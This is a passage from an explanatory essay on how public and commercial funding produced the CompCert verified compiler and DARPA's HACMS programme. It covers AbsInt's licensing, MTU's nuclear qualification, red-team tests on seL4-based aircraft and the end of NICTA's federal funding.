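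The group was small. When the magazine *La Recherche* gave CompCert a prize in 2011, it named four people: Leroy, Sandrine Blazy, Zaynah Dargaye and Jean-Baptiste Tristan. Blazy, Dargaye and Leroy wrote the 2006 paper on the front end, the half of the compiler that reads C. *Experiments in validating formal semantics for C*, published by CNAM in 2007, covers how to write and check a mathematical definition of C that was good enough for the compiler.

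Tristan and Leroy worked on validators, which make an optimisation trustworthy with less work. Proving a clever algorithm correct can take a very long time. With a validator, the algorithm is left unproved, and a second program checks its output every time the compiler runs. If the check fails, the compiler discards the output. Only the checker needs a proof, and it is usually much simpler than the algorithm. In June 2013 the team used this approach to rebuild the register allocator, the part that selects which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage.

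Other people joined to work on particular parts. In 2012, Valentin Robert and Leroy published a paper on proving an alias analysis correct. The analysis works out whether two pointers may lead to the same memory. The same year, Leroy and Blazy published a new version of the compiler's mathematical model of memory with Andrew Appel and Gordon Stewart. Jacques-Henri Jourdan wrote his doctoral thesis on Verasco. When the Association for Computing Machinery gave CompCert its 2021 software system award in May 2022, it named seven winners.

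### Finishing one piece at a time

CompCert suited this arrangement because Leroy could finish parts of it. He published *Formal certification of a compiler back-end* in 2006, about two years after his first experiment. The paper describes a compiler from Cminor, a very simple relative of C, to PowerPC assembly code, with a complete proof that the compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Dassault could not have used it, because nobody writes aircraft software in Cminor, but it was complete as a piece of research. If Leroy had then lost interest, Inria would still have had a proved compiler for a small language that other researchers could have built on.

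At the same point in its schedule, the seL4 team had no theorem about a kernel of any size, because the kernel's invariants made all the proofs depend on one another. CompCert's passes depend on each other much less, so someone can improve one pass without touching the other proofs, as long as its input and output languages stay the same. A single pass is also about the right amount of work for a student on a three-year grant.

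The first public release, in March 2008, accepted only part of C, and the team extended it in about twenty releases up to May 2014. They completed support for goto statements in August 2009, then added expressions with side effects in September 2010 and 64-bit integers in June 2013. The compiler had no full formal definition and proof of floating-point arithmetic until July 2012, more than four years after its first release. Leroy told ACM (2024) that he was relieved not to spend much time debugging the compiler's output. The time saved must have helped a group of this size to keep releasing new versions so often.

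The early releases also let engineers try the compiler long before it was complete. *Towards Formally Verified Optimizing Compilation in Flight Control Software* reports an evaluation for software at level A, the most critical category in aviation. Developers of such software often turn off compiler optimisations, which makes the program slower but lets inspectors match the assembly code to the source line by line. The evaluators wanted to know whether they could rely on CompCert's proof and turn the optimisations back on. They compared the worst-case running time of CompCert's code with that of code from the compiler then in use.

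Working in stages did not remove the risk. Leroy told People of Programming Languages that "the hardest part by far" was the meaning of C, and most of that work came after the back end. He had written C for twenty years and thought he knew it, then discovered that he knew only the subset he used. The 2006 result therefore came from the easier half of the problem. Funders could not take it as proof that the rest would go smoothly, but if they had stopped there, they would still have had a sound result.

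### How much was due to the post?

Inria now has 220 project-teams, with more than 3,900 researchers and engineers, according to *Technical Chief Officer*, its job advertisement for a vacancy in February 2026. Many of them have much the same terms as Leroy had, but almost none have produced anything like CompCert, so a permanent post is not enough on its own.

Leroy had an unusual combination of skills. He had already spent a decade writing a compiler that people used, and he could do the proofs himself, so he did not need a second team. NICTA, by contrast, had found it hard to get people who understood both kernels and proofs. Leroy's work on OCaml also brought him into contact with an engineer who had a problem that suited his skills. Leroy says he tries to "keep an open mind" about other people's problems, and in this case doing so determined what he worked on for more than a decade.

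Compiler verification was also a good problem because its specification is easy to state: the output must behave as the source does. Leroy told ACM that the main difficulty with formal methods is the need for a mathematical specification, and he gave websites and AI applications as examples of software without one. Defining C is still laborious, but a researcher with the same post and a vaguer problem could work for ten years without having a theorem to prove.

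CompCert's small size also mattered. It had taken about three person-years by 2009, so one determined person could do a large share of it. A single Inria researcher would have needed more than two decades to build and prove seL4 alone, and a permanent post doesn't let its holder assign ten people to a proof. A project of that size needs someone who controls a budget, as NICTA's managers did.

Leroy might also have managed without the post. By 2004 he was well known, and the ANR backed him within about a year of his first experiment. A tenured professor might have done the same work more slowly, between lectures. The case for the post is strongest at the start of the project, when Leroy could change direction without asking anybody, and in its later years, when he could go on fixing and extending a compiler whose main results he had already published. Such work earns a researcher much less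 credit than a new idea. According to Leroy's *News archive*, the first paper on the use of CompCert in production for a safety-critical system, in the nuclear industry, appeared in January 2018, about fourteen years after the experiment with constant propagation. That interval was about a decade longer than any grant in the table.

### What has changed at Inria

Inria still hires permanent researchers, but it now offers other posts too. matbesancon mentions a newer permanent post for junior staff, the Inria Starting Faculty Position, which has its own rules for hiring, working conditions and promotion. Other new posts offer more funding but less security. Inria has advertised junior professor chairs with €200,000 to start a research programme, but their holders spend three to six years on a fixed-term contract before they can become permanent senior researchers. Inria's *AI Research Chair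 for Emerging Talent (4-year position)* (2026) comes with up to €1 million for a project and a team.

Leroy had been at Inria for about ten years before he came to the problem that led to CompCert. The first public release followed roughly four years after his first experiment. A chairholder who started on the right problem on the first day could therefore get that far in four years, and with a million euros might go further. But a researcher with a tenure decision three years away would be taking a risk by dropping a successful line of work because of a conversation at a reception.

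SCAI's *Choose France For Science/AI Faculty/AI'm in France* combines the two approaches, advertising permanent posts at universities or Inria that each come with a three-year package to pay for doctoral students, postdocs and engineers. The package provides funding that ordinary posts lack, but only to people who work on AI.

Inria's priorities have moved towards the government's. In its annual report for 2024, Inria called contributing to the nation's digital sovereignty its main mission. It is now also the state's programme agency for digital research, and its *La recherche et l’innovation pour la souveraineté numérique* (2025) lists eight programmes that support France 2030, the government's investment plan. Their subjects include cybersecurity, so a verified compiler might well qualify today. A new idea on a subject outside the list would find it harder to get support. In December 2024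 the elected staff representatives of SNCS (2024), a researchers' union, complained that Inria's new contract with the state gave little space to science and highlighted no scientific topics except the programme agency's. The representatives were worried about the other topics.

A permanent researcher can still work on a topic that no programme covers, but may find it harder to pay for students. Hcéres, the body that evaluates French research institutions, was concerned about the budget as a whole. It recommended that the state commit to a multi-year funding path in its next contract with Inria.

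## What did AbsInt's commercial licence add to public funding?

By 2014 French public money had paid for CompCert, a verified compiler that a few aircraft and nuclear engineers hoped to use in real products. They also needed things that researchers have little reason to provide, such as technical help when the compiler rejected their code and a file of evidence for the regulator. In June 2014 Inria signed an agreement for AbsInt to sell and support CompCert.

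AbsInt, a private company in Saarbrücken in business since 1998, already sold tools to the same kind of engineer. Its aiT calculates the longest time a program can take to run, StackAnalyzer calculates the most stack memory a program can use, and Astrée proves that a C program is free of errors such as division by zero. AbsInt (2015) dates the agreement to the point when CompCert "reached market-ready maturity". NICTA, by contrast, had promised seL4 to a start-up before the proof existed, and then lost ownership of the kernel. Inria still holds the copyright in CompCert jointly with AbsInt.

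### The free version and the paid one

Under the terms in CompCert's licence file, anyone may use the compiler free of charge for teaching, research, evaluation or personal purposes. Academics may modify it, but they must pass on modified versions under the same terms. Inria can revoke the licence and owes users no support or updates. Anyone who wants to make money with the compiler needs a separate contract with AbsInt.

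Some of the source files also carry an open licence, the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). A company can build these files into its own product without publishing the rest of the product, as long as it shares any changes to the files. They include the parser and the formal definitions of C and of two simpler languages that the compiler uses internally, but not the optimisations or most of the back end. So a company can build a program analyser on CompCert's definition of C without paying, but it cannot turn the whole compiler into a rival product. Until May 2021 these files were under the stricter GNU General Public License, which General Dynamics had used to release seL4.

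AbsInt's customers get several things that academic users do not. AbsInt's *Try CompCert now* lists the main ones. The extra processor, TriCore, appears in the announcement that Aerospace Innovations carried in 2026 but not on the academic project's list.

| | Academic version | Commercial version |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | By individual quote, after a free 30-day trial |
| Processors | ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V, x86 | The same, plus TriCore |
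| Check of the final machine code | None supplied | Valex, a separate tool |
| Help | Mailing list | Training and professional support |
| Evidence for regulators | The published proofs | The proofs and a Qualification Support Kit |

The sales and royalty figures and the text of the agreement are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the licence earns, whether any of the money reaches Inria's researchers, or whether AbsInt's rights are exclusive.

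### What AbsInt does for the money

CompCert's proof stops at assembly code. An ordinary assembler and linker then turn that code into the file that runs on the processor, and either could introduce a mistake. Valex checks for such mistakes by translating the finished file's instructions back and comparing them, function by function, with an internal record of the assembly code that CompCert saves. It also checks that each variable has the right size, starting value and place in memory. This takes much less work than proving an assembler and linker correct, and customers can keep the ones they have. In 2018 Valex worked only for PowerPC, and AbsInt later added ARM.

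In safety-critical industries, a developer who relies on a tool must show an assessor that it is fit for the job, a process called qualification. The Qualification Support Kit helps the developer assemble that evidence. AbsInt's *CompCert release 17.10* lists a kit for Valex that covers the main car and aircraft standards. This work seems unlikely to earn a researcher a paper or a promotion.

AbsInt also contributes to the version that academics use. In June 2015 it added most of the information that lets an engineer inspect a program's variables in a debugger. The source code has been on GitHub since September 2014, in a repository under AbsInt's name. The 2021 Software System Award from the Association for Computing Machinery is further evidence. Three of its seven winners had not shared the *La Recherche* prize in 2011, and according to AbsInt's *A compiler to be trusted* (2022), two of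 the three, Michael Schmidt and Bernhard Schommer, worked at AbsInt. (Schommer was also at Saarland University.)

Sales may not have funded all of AbsInt's work on CompCert. AbsInt's *Our partners* mentions dozens of German, European and international research projects in which the company has taken part, and one project, Scale4Edge, included work on the compiler.

### A compiler for emergency generators

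The best-documented customer is MTU Friedrichshafen, which makes diesel engines for emergency generators at nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, these generators power the systems that control and cool the reactor. MTU also writes the software that controls the engines.

*Practical Experience on Integrating and Qualifying a Formally Verified Optimizing Compiler* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018), written by staff from MTU, AbsInt and Inria, is the main account of MTU's switch to CompCert. MTU had been using a conventional commercial compiler, and new bugs in it turned up from time to time. Engineers had to assess each one and sometimes change their code and review checklists. Once the supplier dropped support for the version MTU used, MTU had two options, neither of which it liked: pay the supplier to check whether bugs in later versions also affected the old one, or pay to qualify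 a newer version.

To qualify CompCert, MTU divided the path from source code to machine code into stages and found separate evidence for each. The proof covered the translation and optimisation passes. MTU tested the preprocessor, a program that prepares C files for the compiler, and used Valex to check the assembler and linker. It also used Astrée to show that its own code had no undefined behaviour, an assumption the proof depends on. Because the proof left out parts of the parsing stage, MTU ran a public test suite. It then had to qualify Astrée and Valex. The compiler proof therefore replaced only part of the usual evidence, and AbsInt sold Astrée and Valex, which supplied some of the rest.

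The code hardly had to change. MTU made one related change to the C source and wrote some assembly code by hand to handle interrupts. AbsInt's *User story* reports that MTU qualified the compiler in November 2017 under IEC 60880, category A, the nuclear standard for software with the most important safety functions. The qualification also met the third software level of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related systems.

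The new code reduced the worst-case load on the processor by about 28% and worst-case stack memory use by about 40%. These gains are larger than most users would see, because MTU, like many developers of aircraft software, had run its old compiler with optimisation switched off. The comparison is fair for MTU, which was willing to switch optimisation on only because CompCert's optimisations had been proved correct. A firm that already optimises its code would probably lose speed. By AbsInt's own figures, CompCert's code usually runs twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC, a widely used free compiler, but 20% slower than GCC's code at a high optimisation setting.

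MTU has not published a start date for the qualification, which finished 26 months after AbsInt put the compiler on sale and 41 months after the agreement with Inria. Kästner and colleagues report that CompCert had handled everything in MTU's chosen subset of C for more than five years, which suggests that engineers were trying it by 2012. AbsInt says the switch reduced development time and costs, but gives no figures.

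Qualifying CompCert for aircraft took much longer. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues had reported on Airbus's trial in February 2012. Verimag, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble that took part in the Verasco project, lists certification by the civil aviation authorities among the project's objectives, but Verasco ended in 2015. The qualification came at the beginning of 2026, for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. Developers of critical aircraft software could then, for the first time, claim credit for using a compiler towards certification under DO-178C, the guidance that regulators apply to such software. AbsInt carried out the qualification with guidance from Airbus, and CompCert's news page calls it "a huge effort".

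A four-year grant could pay for studying the problem, but solving it required an organisation that expected to sell the result and would still be working on the same compiler a decade later.

### Why sales could not have paid for the proof

CompCert officially started in 2005. The licensing agreement came about nine years later, the first commercial release after about ten years, MTU's qualification after twelve, and the qualification for aircraft after twenty-one. Leroy's team had a complete proof for a large part of C by July 2009, but nobody could buy a licence until more than six years later.

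At seL4's rate of about $139,000 a person-year, Leroy's three person-years up to 2009 would have cost roughly $420,000. French salaries may have been lower, and the figure leaves out the work between 2009 and 2014. An investor who put in $420,000 in 2007 and wanted a 20% annual return would have needed about $1.8 million by 2015, when AbsInt was just starting to sell the compiler. A specialist compiler might eventually earn that much.

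But nobody could have known this in 2005. An investor would have had to bet that Leroy could finish the proof and define the meaning of C precisely, that assessors would accept a proof as evidence, and that enough firms would then pay. By 2014 the first two questions were settled, and Airbus's trial had given some reason for optimism about the others. The French state had carried the scientific risks before AbsInt took on the product, with its commercial and regulatory risks. The state could do this because neither Inria's permanent posts nor the ANR's grants depended on a sale.

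### Steady maintenance

A verified compiler needs maintenance even if nobody finds a bug in it. Processors gain new instructions, the C standard changes, and new versions of the proof assistant can break old proofs. Many entries on CompCert's news page note that the proofs now work with the latest version of Coq or Rocq.

The academic version had 22 numbered releases between the agreement and February 2026, or about two a year, down from about three a year before the agreement. AbsInt's arrival therefore did not speed up releases, though a mature compiler also needs fewer of them. The latest, *CompCert 3.17*, is a typical maintenance release. It corrects the treatment of some switch statements, makes RISC-V code more compact, stops the compiler from sometimes choosing a form of memory access that 64-bit ARM chips do not support, and adds compatibility with Rocq 9.1. AbsInt also publishes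 commercial releases, such as *CompCert release 25.04*, which adds options for ARM and improves error messages.

The news page rarely credits changes to anyone, so it is impossible to tell how much of this AbsInt paid for. But the company clearly has a reason to keep going, because a customer like MTU needs AbsInt's Astrée to complete the argument for CompCert. MTU also used the company's aiT and StackAnalyzer to measure the results. AbsInt might therefore profit from CompCert even if licences for the compiler alone brought in little. Since May 2018, CompCert has also let programmers put notes in their source code, which it passes on to AbsInt's analysers.

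The main advantage of the arrangement seems to be continued maintenance. Research funders are usually reluctant to keep paying for new releases of the same software, but a firm can't easily stop maintaining a compiler when its customers in nuclear power and aviation have based safety cases on it.

### The price of a single owner

The most obvious drawback is that most people can't use CompCert in their work without paying. The citation for a second award, which IRISA reproduces, refers to "noncommercial open-source licenses", but the usual definition of open source does not allow a ban on commercial use. The project's README states, "CompCert is not free software." For example, a small firm that makes medical devices can evaluate the compiler for free but must then negotiate a price it can't look up in advance.

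The licence probably also reduces the number of contributors, though no one has measured this. A company has little reason to improve a compiler if it must pay another company to use the improvement. Academics can still extend CompCert. Kästner and colleagues noted in 2018 that it did not yet optimise loops or reorder instructions to suit the processor. Researchers have since added both optimisations to a separate version, which Verimag's *the Chamois CompCert Compiler* describes as well tested and actively maintained. CompCert's news page lists neither optimisation in any release up to 3.17. The licence may not be why they are missing, since whoever accepts a new optimisation must also maintain its proof, and a small team may not want the extra work.

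Customers also depend heavily on one private company. If a new owner closed AbsInt's compiler business, as General Dynamics closed the Australian office of Open Kernel Labs, the academic source code and proofs would survive, and Inria could perhaps license them to someone else. But customers might lose Valex, the qualification kits and the people who know how to satisfy an assessor. seL4's foundation spreads this risk more widely, across several paying members.

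As a middle course, Inria could have put the whole compiler under an open licence in 2014 and left AbsInt to sell support, Valex and qualification kits. MTU would have needed most of those anyway. But a competitor could then have sold support for the same compiler without paying for its upkeep, and AbsInt might have been less willing to spend years on the aircraft qualification. Which effect would have been larger depends on how much of AbsInt's income comes from the licence and how much from the services around it, which only AbsInt knows.

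## What did DARPA pay for, and what did it rely on others to fund?

DARPA paid researchers to put verified software into real vehicles, and paid professional hackers to attack the results. The programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), cost about $103 million from 2012 to 2017. NICTA had already proved seL4 correct, so DARPA did not have to pay for that. DARPA expected the armed services and their contractors to pay for most of the work after the demonstrations.

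### How a DARPA programme works

DARPA hires programme managers, usually for three to five years. Each designs a programme around a technical goal, picks universities and companies to do the work, and pays them until a fixed end date. The agency's budget is large enough to run many programmes at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018) puts DARPA's request for fiscal year 2019 at $3.44 billion.

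Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist, presented HACMS to possible contractors at a proposers' day on 21 February 2012. Her programme was to last four and a half years, in three 18-month phases, each ending with an attack on the vehicles. DARPA offered procurement contracts and several kinds of agreement, but "NO GRANTS", according to its slides from the day, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). It could accept all, some or none of the proposals. It also wanted at least the right to use the resulting software, including the source code, for government purposes.

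A test at the end of a phase lets the agency stop paying if a team, or the whole idea, is doing badly. Some programmes also make teams compete throughout. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) describes a contest to design parts of an amphibious fighting vehicle, in which only the winning design was built. HACMS applicants competed for contracts, but DARPA told them in the slides that it would not rank the teams against each other and did not expect to drop any between phases, so the tests worked mostly as deadlines.

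The deadlines were still strict. The researchers had to deliver a working vehicle every 18 months, and an unfinished proof would not have met that requirement.

### The vehicles and the teams

DARPA divided the work into five areas. Vehicle makers supplied military vehicles and explained them to the other groups. Two groups of researchers developed tools, one for operating systems and the other for control systems. A fourth group combined the pieces, and a "red team" of professional security testers attacked the results. The tool researchers needed no security clearance, which must have made it easier for an Australian institute such as NICTA to join.

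Most of these researchers could not have worked directly on a military helicopter. DARPA got round this by pairing vehicles, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). Everyone could take apart the first vehicle in each pair, but only people connected with the manufacturer had access to the second. The Air Team's open vehicle was a hobbyist's quadcopter, and its restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry up to two pilots. Researchers tried their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2015) also lists an unmanned ground vehicle and an American-built car.

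Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led a team that included the software company Galois, Data61 (formerly NICTA), the engineering laboratory HRL and the University of Minnesota, according to Daigle's *Rockwell Collins and HACMS team to secure DARPA platforms from cyberattacks* (2017).

In the first phase, the Air Team rebuilt the quadcopter's software in 16 months. The team moved the original software, a single block of code with no security, to a slightly more powerful processor and began to replace it piece by piece. Galois created Ivory, a programming language that produces C code free of memory errors, and used it to rewrite much of the flight control and the communication with the ground. NICTA built a small operating system called eChronos. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota wrote tools that used the guarantees of individual components to work out how the whole aircraft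 would behave. The rebuilt quadcopter could keep itself stable and hold its height and direction, but its navigation between GPS points was only about 80% finished.

seL4 arrived in the second phase, when the team added a second processor so that the quadcopter would resemble the Little Bird more closely. One computer flew the aircraft. The other handled communication and flight plans, and ran seL4 with two separate partitions. The team put the security-critical code in one partition and deliberately put unverified software, a camera application running on Linux, in the other. They did this because a manufacturer can rarely replace all of its software. Boeing set up the Little Bird in a similar way, and it flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned.

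In the third phase the researchers added a geofence, which overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. They also began looking for users elsewhere in the military.

### The cost

DARPA's budget documents give a figure for each fiscal year, which starts the previous October. The later documents are *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017) and *Information & Communications Technology*.

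| Fiscal year | HACMS budget (US$ million) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8.3 | Reported afterwards |
| 2013 | 16.1 | Planned |
| 2014 | 23.9 | Reported afterwards |
| 2015 | 24.0 | Planned |
| 2016 | 20.5 | Reported afterwards |
| 2017 | 10.3 | Reported afterwards |
| Total | 103.0 | |

The total could be off by a few million dollars, because two of the figures are planned amounts. Plans did change for 2016, when the programme got about 40% less than the $34.5 million DARPA had requested.

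Even in its largest year, HACMS took less than 1% of DARPA's budget of roughly $3 billion. That is close to seL4's share of NICTA's federal funding, so DARPA, like NICTA, could have afforded a failure. But HACMS cost more than twenty times the A$4–5 million that Heiser estimated for the kernel and its proof, even counting one Australian dollar as one US dollar. Much of the difference must come from the number of organisations, the helicopter flights and the repeated attacks. The budget documents don't break the spending down by contractor, so they don't show how much reached the seL4 team.

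### What the attackers could do

The red team first attacked the unmodified vehicles, with six weeks of unrestricted access to them, their documentation and their source code. It found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It took control of the quadcopter from its legitimate operator in mid-flight. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, because the manufacturer had probably worried more about losing control of the aircraft than about a stranger taking over.

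DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on its website, says Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the Little Bird helicopter. The red team quickly got into the helicopter's computer system and then reached the computer that flew it.

After the rebuild, the red team had another six weeks and failed to get into the quadcopter remotely. A testing expert at DARPA said the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". At the end of the second phase, the red team failed against both aircraft, even though it again had the source code and, according to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, its members had sat in on design meetings.

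DARPA then gave the attackers full administrator rights in the Linux partition and let them run any code there, as if they had already broken in. They could wreck the camera application but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. They repeated the attack on the quadcopter while it was in the air, with the same result.

DARPA's case study describes a similar attack on the Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots aboard. The 2017 paper reports an in-flight attack only on the quadcopter, and says the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Both accounts may be right, since the programme continued after the second phase, but the story that the pilots risked their lives depends on DARPA's account.

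These are good results, though the rules favoured the defenders in some respects. The attackers could not touch the vehicles and had only six weeks, less time than a real enemy would have. DARPA reasonably concentrated on remote attacks, which an enemy could launch against many vehicles at once. It also assumed that the hardware was correct. Jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter.

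There was also no comparison vehicle, so the first-phase result does not show how much of the improvement came from formal methods. The Air Team gave the quadcopter a new processor, a new structure and a check that every message came from someone with the right credentials. A competent team using ordinary methods could have added that check, which alone might have stopped the original attack. The test with administrator rights is more convincing, because the attackers were already inside and the kernel was one of the main things in their way.

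### What had a proof and what did not

DARPA says in its case study that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods", and compares the result to a mathematical proof. The team did not prove all 80,000 lines correct, though a reader could easily conclude that it did, and it could hardly have done so in 16 months. Fisher and colleagues count about 480,000 lines of proof for seL4's 10,000 lines of C. At that rate, 80,000 lines of code would have needed nearly four million lines of proof.

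The team proved different things about different parts:

| Part | What the researchers established |
|---|---|
| seL4, on the mission computer | The C code matches its specification, and suitably configured partitions cannot interfere with each other |
| Rewritten quadcopter software | No memory errors; the aircraft rejects malformed or unauthenticated messages and eventually acts on valid ones that reach it |
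| The Little Bird's geofence and its check for being on the ground | Full functional correctness, by the end of the third phase |
| Linux and the camera application | Nothing; seL4 kept them apart from the rest |
| Hardware | Nothing; DARPA assumed it was correct |

The properties in the second row are much weaker than those in the first. A flight controller with no memory errors can still crash the aircraft because of a wrong formula. But memory errors are among the bugs that hackers exploit most, and a language like Ivory rules them out across a large program at a small fraction of the cost of a full proof. That made it good value for DARPA, which wanted to keep attackers out.

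Isolating unverified code reduced the cost further. DARPA's call for proposals, also titled *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), had asked for a "clean-slate" approach in which tools would generate much of the code from specifications. By 2017, Fisher and colleagues were recommending something closer to a "cyber-retrofit", in which a manufacturer would rebuild the critical parts and put everything else, unverified, in a partition. They compared this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes by giving it new foundations.

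The retrofit depends on a kernel that keeps the partitions apart. Without seL4 or something like it, the Air Team would have had to trust an ordinary kernel or spend much of the programme verifying a new one.

### Who paid for the seL4 proof?

DARPA did not fund the original seL4 proof, though people often credit it with doing so. Heiser was already correcting this mistake in 2014. DARPA's HACMS programme could not have funded the proof, because NICTA's team finished it more than two years before the programme had a budget.

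DARPA's people agree with him about the order of events. Fisher's slides from 2012 list seL4 and CompCert as existing achievements. Five years later, Fisher and colleagues wrote that the two systems were "crucial" to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS, because they gave some confidence that it could succeed. seL4 also became a component, but CompCert seems to have served mainly as evidence, since they describe no use of it on either aircraft.

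DARPA did not pay for the seL4 proof, but it is easy to think it did. DARPA's paper *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* describes seL4 at length among tools from DARPA programmes, and does not mention who paid for the proof. It also dates the "revolution" in practical formal methods to a HACMS demonstration in 2016, seven years after the proof. DARPA did fund the team that had made seL4, but only for later work. The team built eChronos for HACMS, and the Air Team used a version of seL4 with new features for real-time work.

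DARPA also relied on earlier spending for the tools. One of Fisher's slides quoted Klein on how much of the effort in such projects went into reusable tools and models. This effort is easy to overlook in the 2017 paper, because its table lists 13 person-years for seL4 and the nine more spent on tools and methods appear only in the text.

Fisher also pointed to SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true and can settle many small steps in a proof. The best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds on a set of 80 problems, while its successor about a decade later took 40 on the same machine. That is a factor of 25, though the paper calls it two orders of magnitude. Researchers in many countries produced these improvements. Several US agencies had funded formal methods over the previous half-century, so some of the money was American, but HACMS paid for none of that earlier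 work.

### Could DARPA have bought the proof itself?

A programme the length of HACMS would have been just long enough for the main seL4 project, which began in April 2005 and took 52 months. HACMS was to last 54 months.

The tests in between would have been the problem, because DARPA would have learned a little from them about the kernel and almost nothing about whether the proof would succeed. On the HACMS timetable, the first would have come in autumn 2006, when a red team could have attacked a prototype but nobody had proved a theorem about it. The second would have come in spring 2008, before the team had linked the detailed design to the C code.

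A good programme manager could have chosen other milestones, such as the number of statements still to prove, but would probably have left before the project ended. A successor would then have had to defend an expensive project without a demonstration. Fisher had returned to Tufts University by the time of the 2017 paper. Her departure did little visible harm to HACMS, whose aims anyone could understand after watching one attack on the quadcopter.

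DARPA's model worked well for HACMS because the largest scientific risk was already gone. The remaining question was whether engineers could build useful vehicles around verified parts, and a team can make visible progress on that in 18 months. The deadlines probably also helped by forcing researchers who might have kept improving their own tools to combine them into a vehicle that flew.

### What happened after the demonstrations

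Fisher and colleagues hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which military buyers would start to require proofs in their contracts, and companies would learn the methods to win the work and then use them for civilian products such as pacemakers.

DARPA spent part of the third phase trying to start this cycle. Researchers studied how to apply their tools to small ground robots, military trucks, control systems on ships, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some also produced a working demonstration on part of the system. Fisher also credits HACMS with a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act that directed the Defense Department to study formal methods, which is much less than requiring them in purchases.

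The quadcopter's code and many of the tools are public, and DARPA reports successful work on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks since the Little Bird tests. It also says that many tools have moved to the armed services "for further maturation and operational use". But neither its case study nor its later paper names a military system in regular service that runs software from HACMS. On its web page, also titled *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, DARPA acknowledges that "broad adoption is needed".

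In June 2025, more than eight years after the last planned test, Fisher was still trying to persuade contractors. She was then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office and has since moved to ARIA, a British research funding agency. In Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack*, she compared the defence industry to people who know how to lock their doors and windows but choose not to. She thought this was partly complacency, because no hack had yet caused a national security disaster.

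There are also more ordinary reasons. Fisher and colleagues cited a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. In its later paper, DARPA admits that the tools are less polished than conventional ones and that engineers need time to learn them, but argues that companies recover the investment through better security, shorter development and higher quality. If the savings were large and certain, though, profit-seeking contractors would probably have needed less persuasion. They may doubt the savings, or expect the military to get most of the benefit while they pay for the training.

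Customers' requirements are probably the larger part of the explanation. MTU could use CompCert's proof to satisfy its regulators, but a defence contractor gets no such credit for a proof if its contract requires only the usual tests. Fisher and colleagues anticipated this in 2017, writing that full proofs would probably always cost too much for some industries unless regulators, insurers or liability law required them. DARPA can show the armed services what is possible, but it doesn't write their purchasing rules.

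### What DARPA has bought since

DARPA continued to fund the subject after HACMS ended. Its next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, built on HACMS and had $17 million in fiscal year 2018, the first year in which HACMS had no funding. DARPA's funding was therefore almost continuous, but research groups had to win new contracts under a programme with new goals. DARPA's web page lists ten programmes in this area, including one to translate C into a safer language and another to speed up software certification.

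PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) addresses two obstacles that HACMS left by developing tools to guide ordinary engineers towards designs that are easier to prove things about, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when software changes. The seL4 team had found such repairs laborious. PROVERS has also paid for recent proofs about seL4. DARPA's descriptions of the programme give no budget.

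The Resilient Software Systems Capstone, which DARPA launched in 2024, is closer to HACMS. It aims to apply formal methods to one working platform from each armed service. The Air Force was the first to name one, the MQ-9 Reaper drone, in June 2025. Fisher expected projects to begin within a month or two with the Army, the Navy and NASA, which was standing in for the Space Force.

DARPA announced the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator at the same time and called it a "mini" capstone. It offers seed funding to companies that develop formal-methods tools for defence firms. DARPA had not yet asked companies for proposals at the launch, and Breaking Defense's report gives no figure for the money available.

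The Accelerator is a response to a gap that HACMS left. A contractor that wants to use these methods needs a supplier that will still provide support in ten years. AbsInt provides this kind of support for CompCert. Seed funding can help a similar company start, but the company will survive only if defence firms keep buying from it.

The Capstone is a more direct test of demand, because a service has to work with the software on a platform it flies. The Air Force and DARPA chose the MQ-9 partly because it presented lower technical and "cultural" barriers than other systems. That is a reasonable place to start, but success there would be weaker evidence of demand in programmes whose managers and engineers are harder to convince.

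## What happened to the seL4 team when NICTA was folded into CSIRO's Data61?

While NICTA's researchers were writing software for DARPA's aircraft, the Australian government decided to stop funding NICTA. The seL4 team, Trustworthy Systems, moved into Data61, a new unit of the national science agency, CSIRO. The team survived the merger but shrank. Five years later CSIRO disbanded it for different reasons, and a university provided six months of funding. Since then, companies and several foreign governments have paid for the seL4 proofs one piece at a time.

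### The end of NICTA, 2014–2016

The federal budget of May 2014 gave NICTA A$84.9 million for two more years and nothing after June 2016. Computerworld reported that the communications department and the Australian Research Council each paid about A$21 million per year. The news was not a complete surprise after the 2013 phase-out decision, but it ended any hope of another late extension.

Malcolm Turnbull, the communications minister, argued that NICTA's commercial revenue was growing quickly and that NICTA could soon "stand on its own feet". To replace the federal money, it would have had to earn about five times as much as it expected for 2014–15. Its chief executive, Hugh Durrant-Whyte, thought this was impossible. He said that even if half the budget came from sales and licences, somebody still had to pay for the core research that produced them. He knew of no research organisation that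 operated entirely on outside money.

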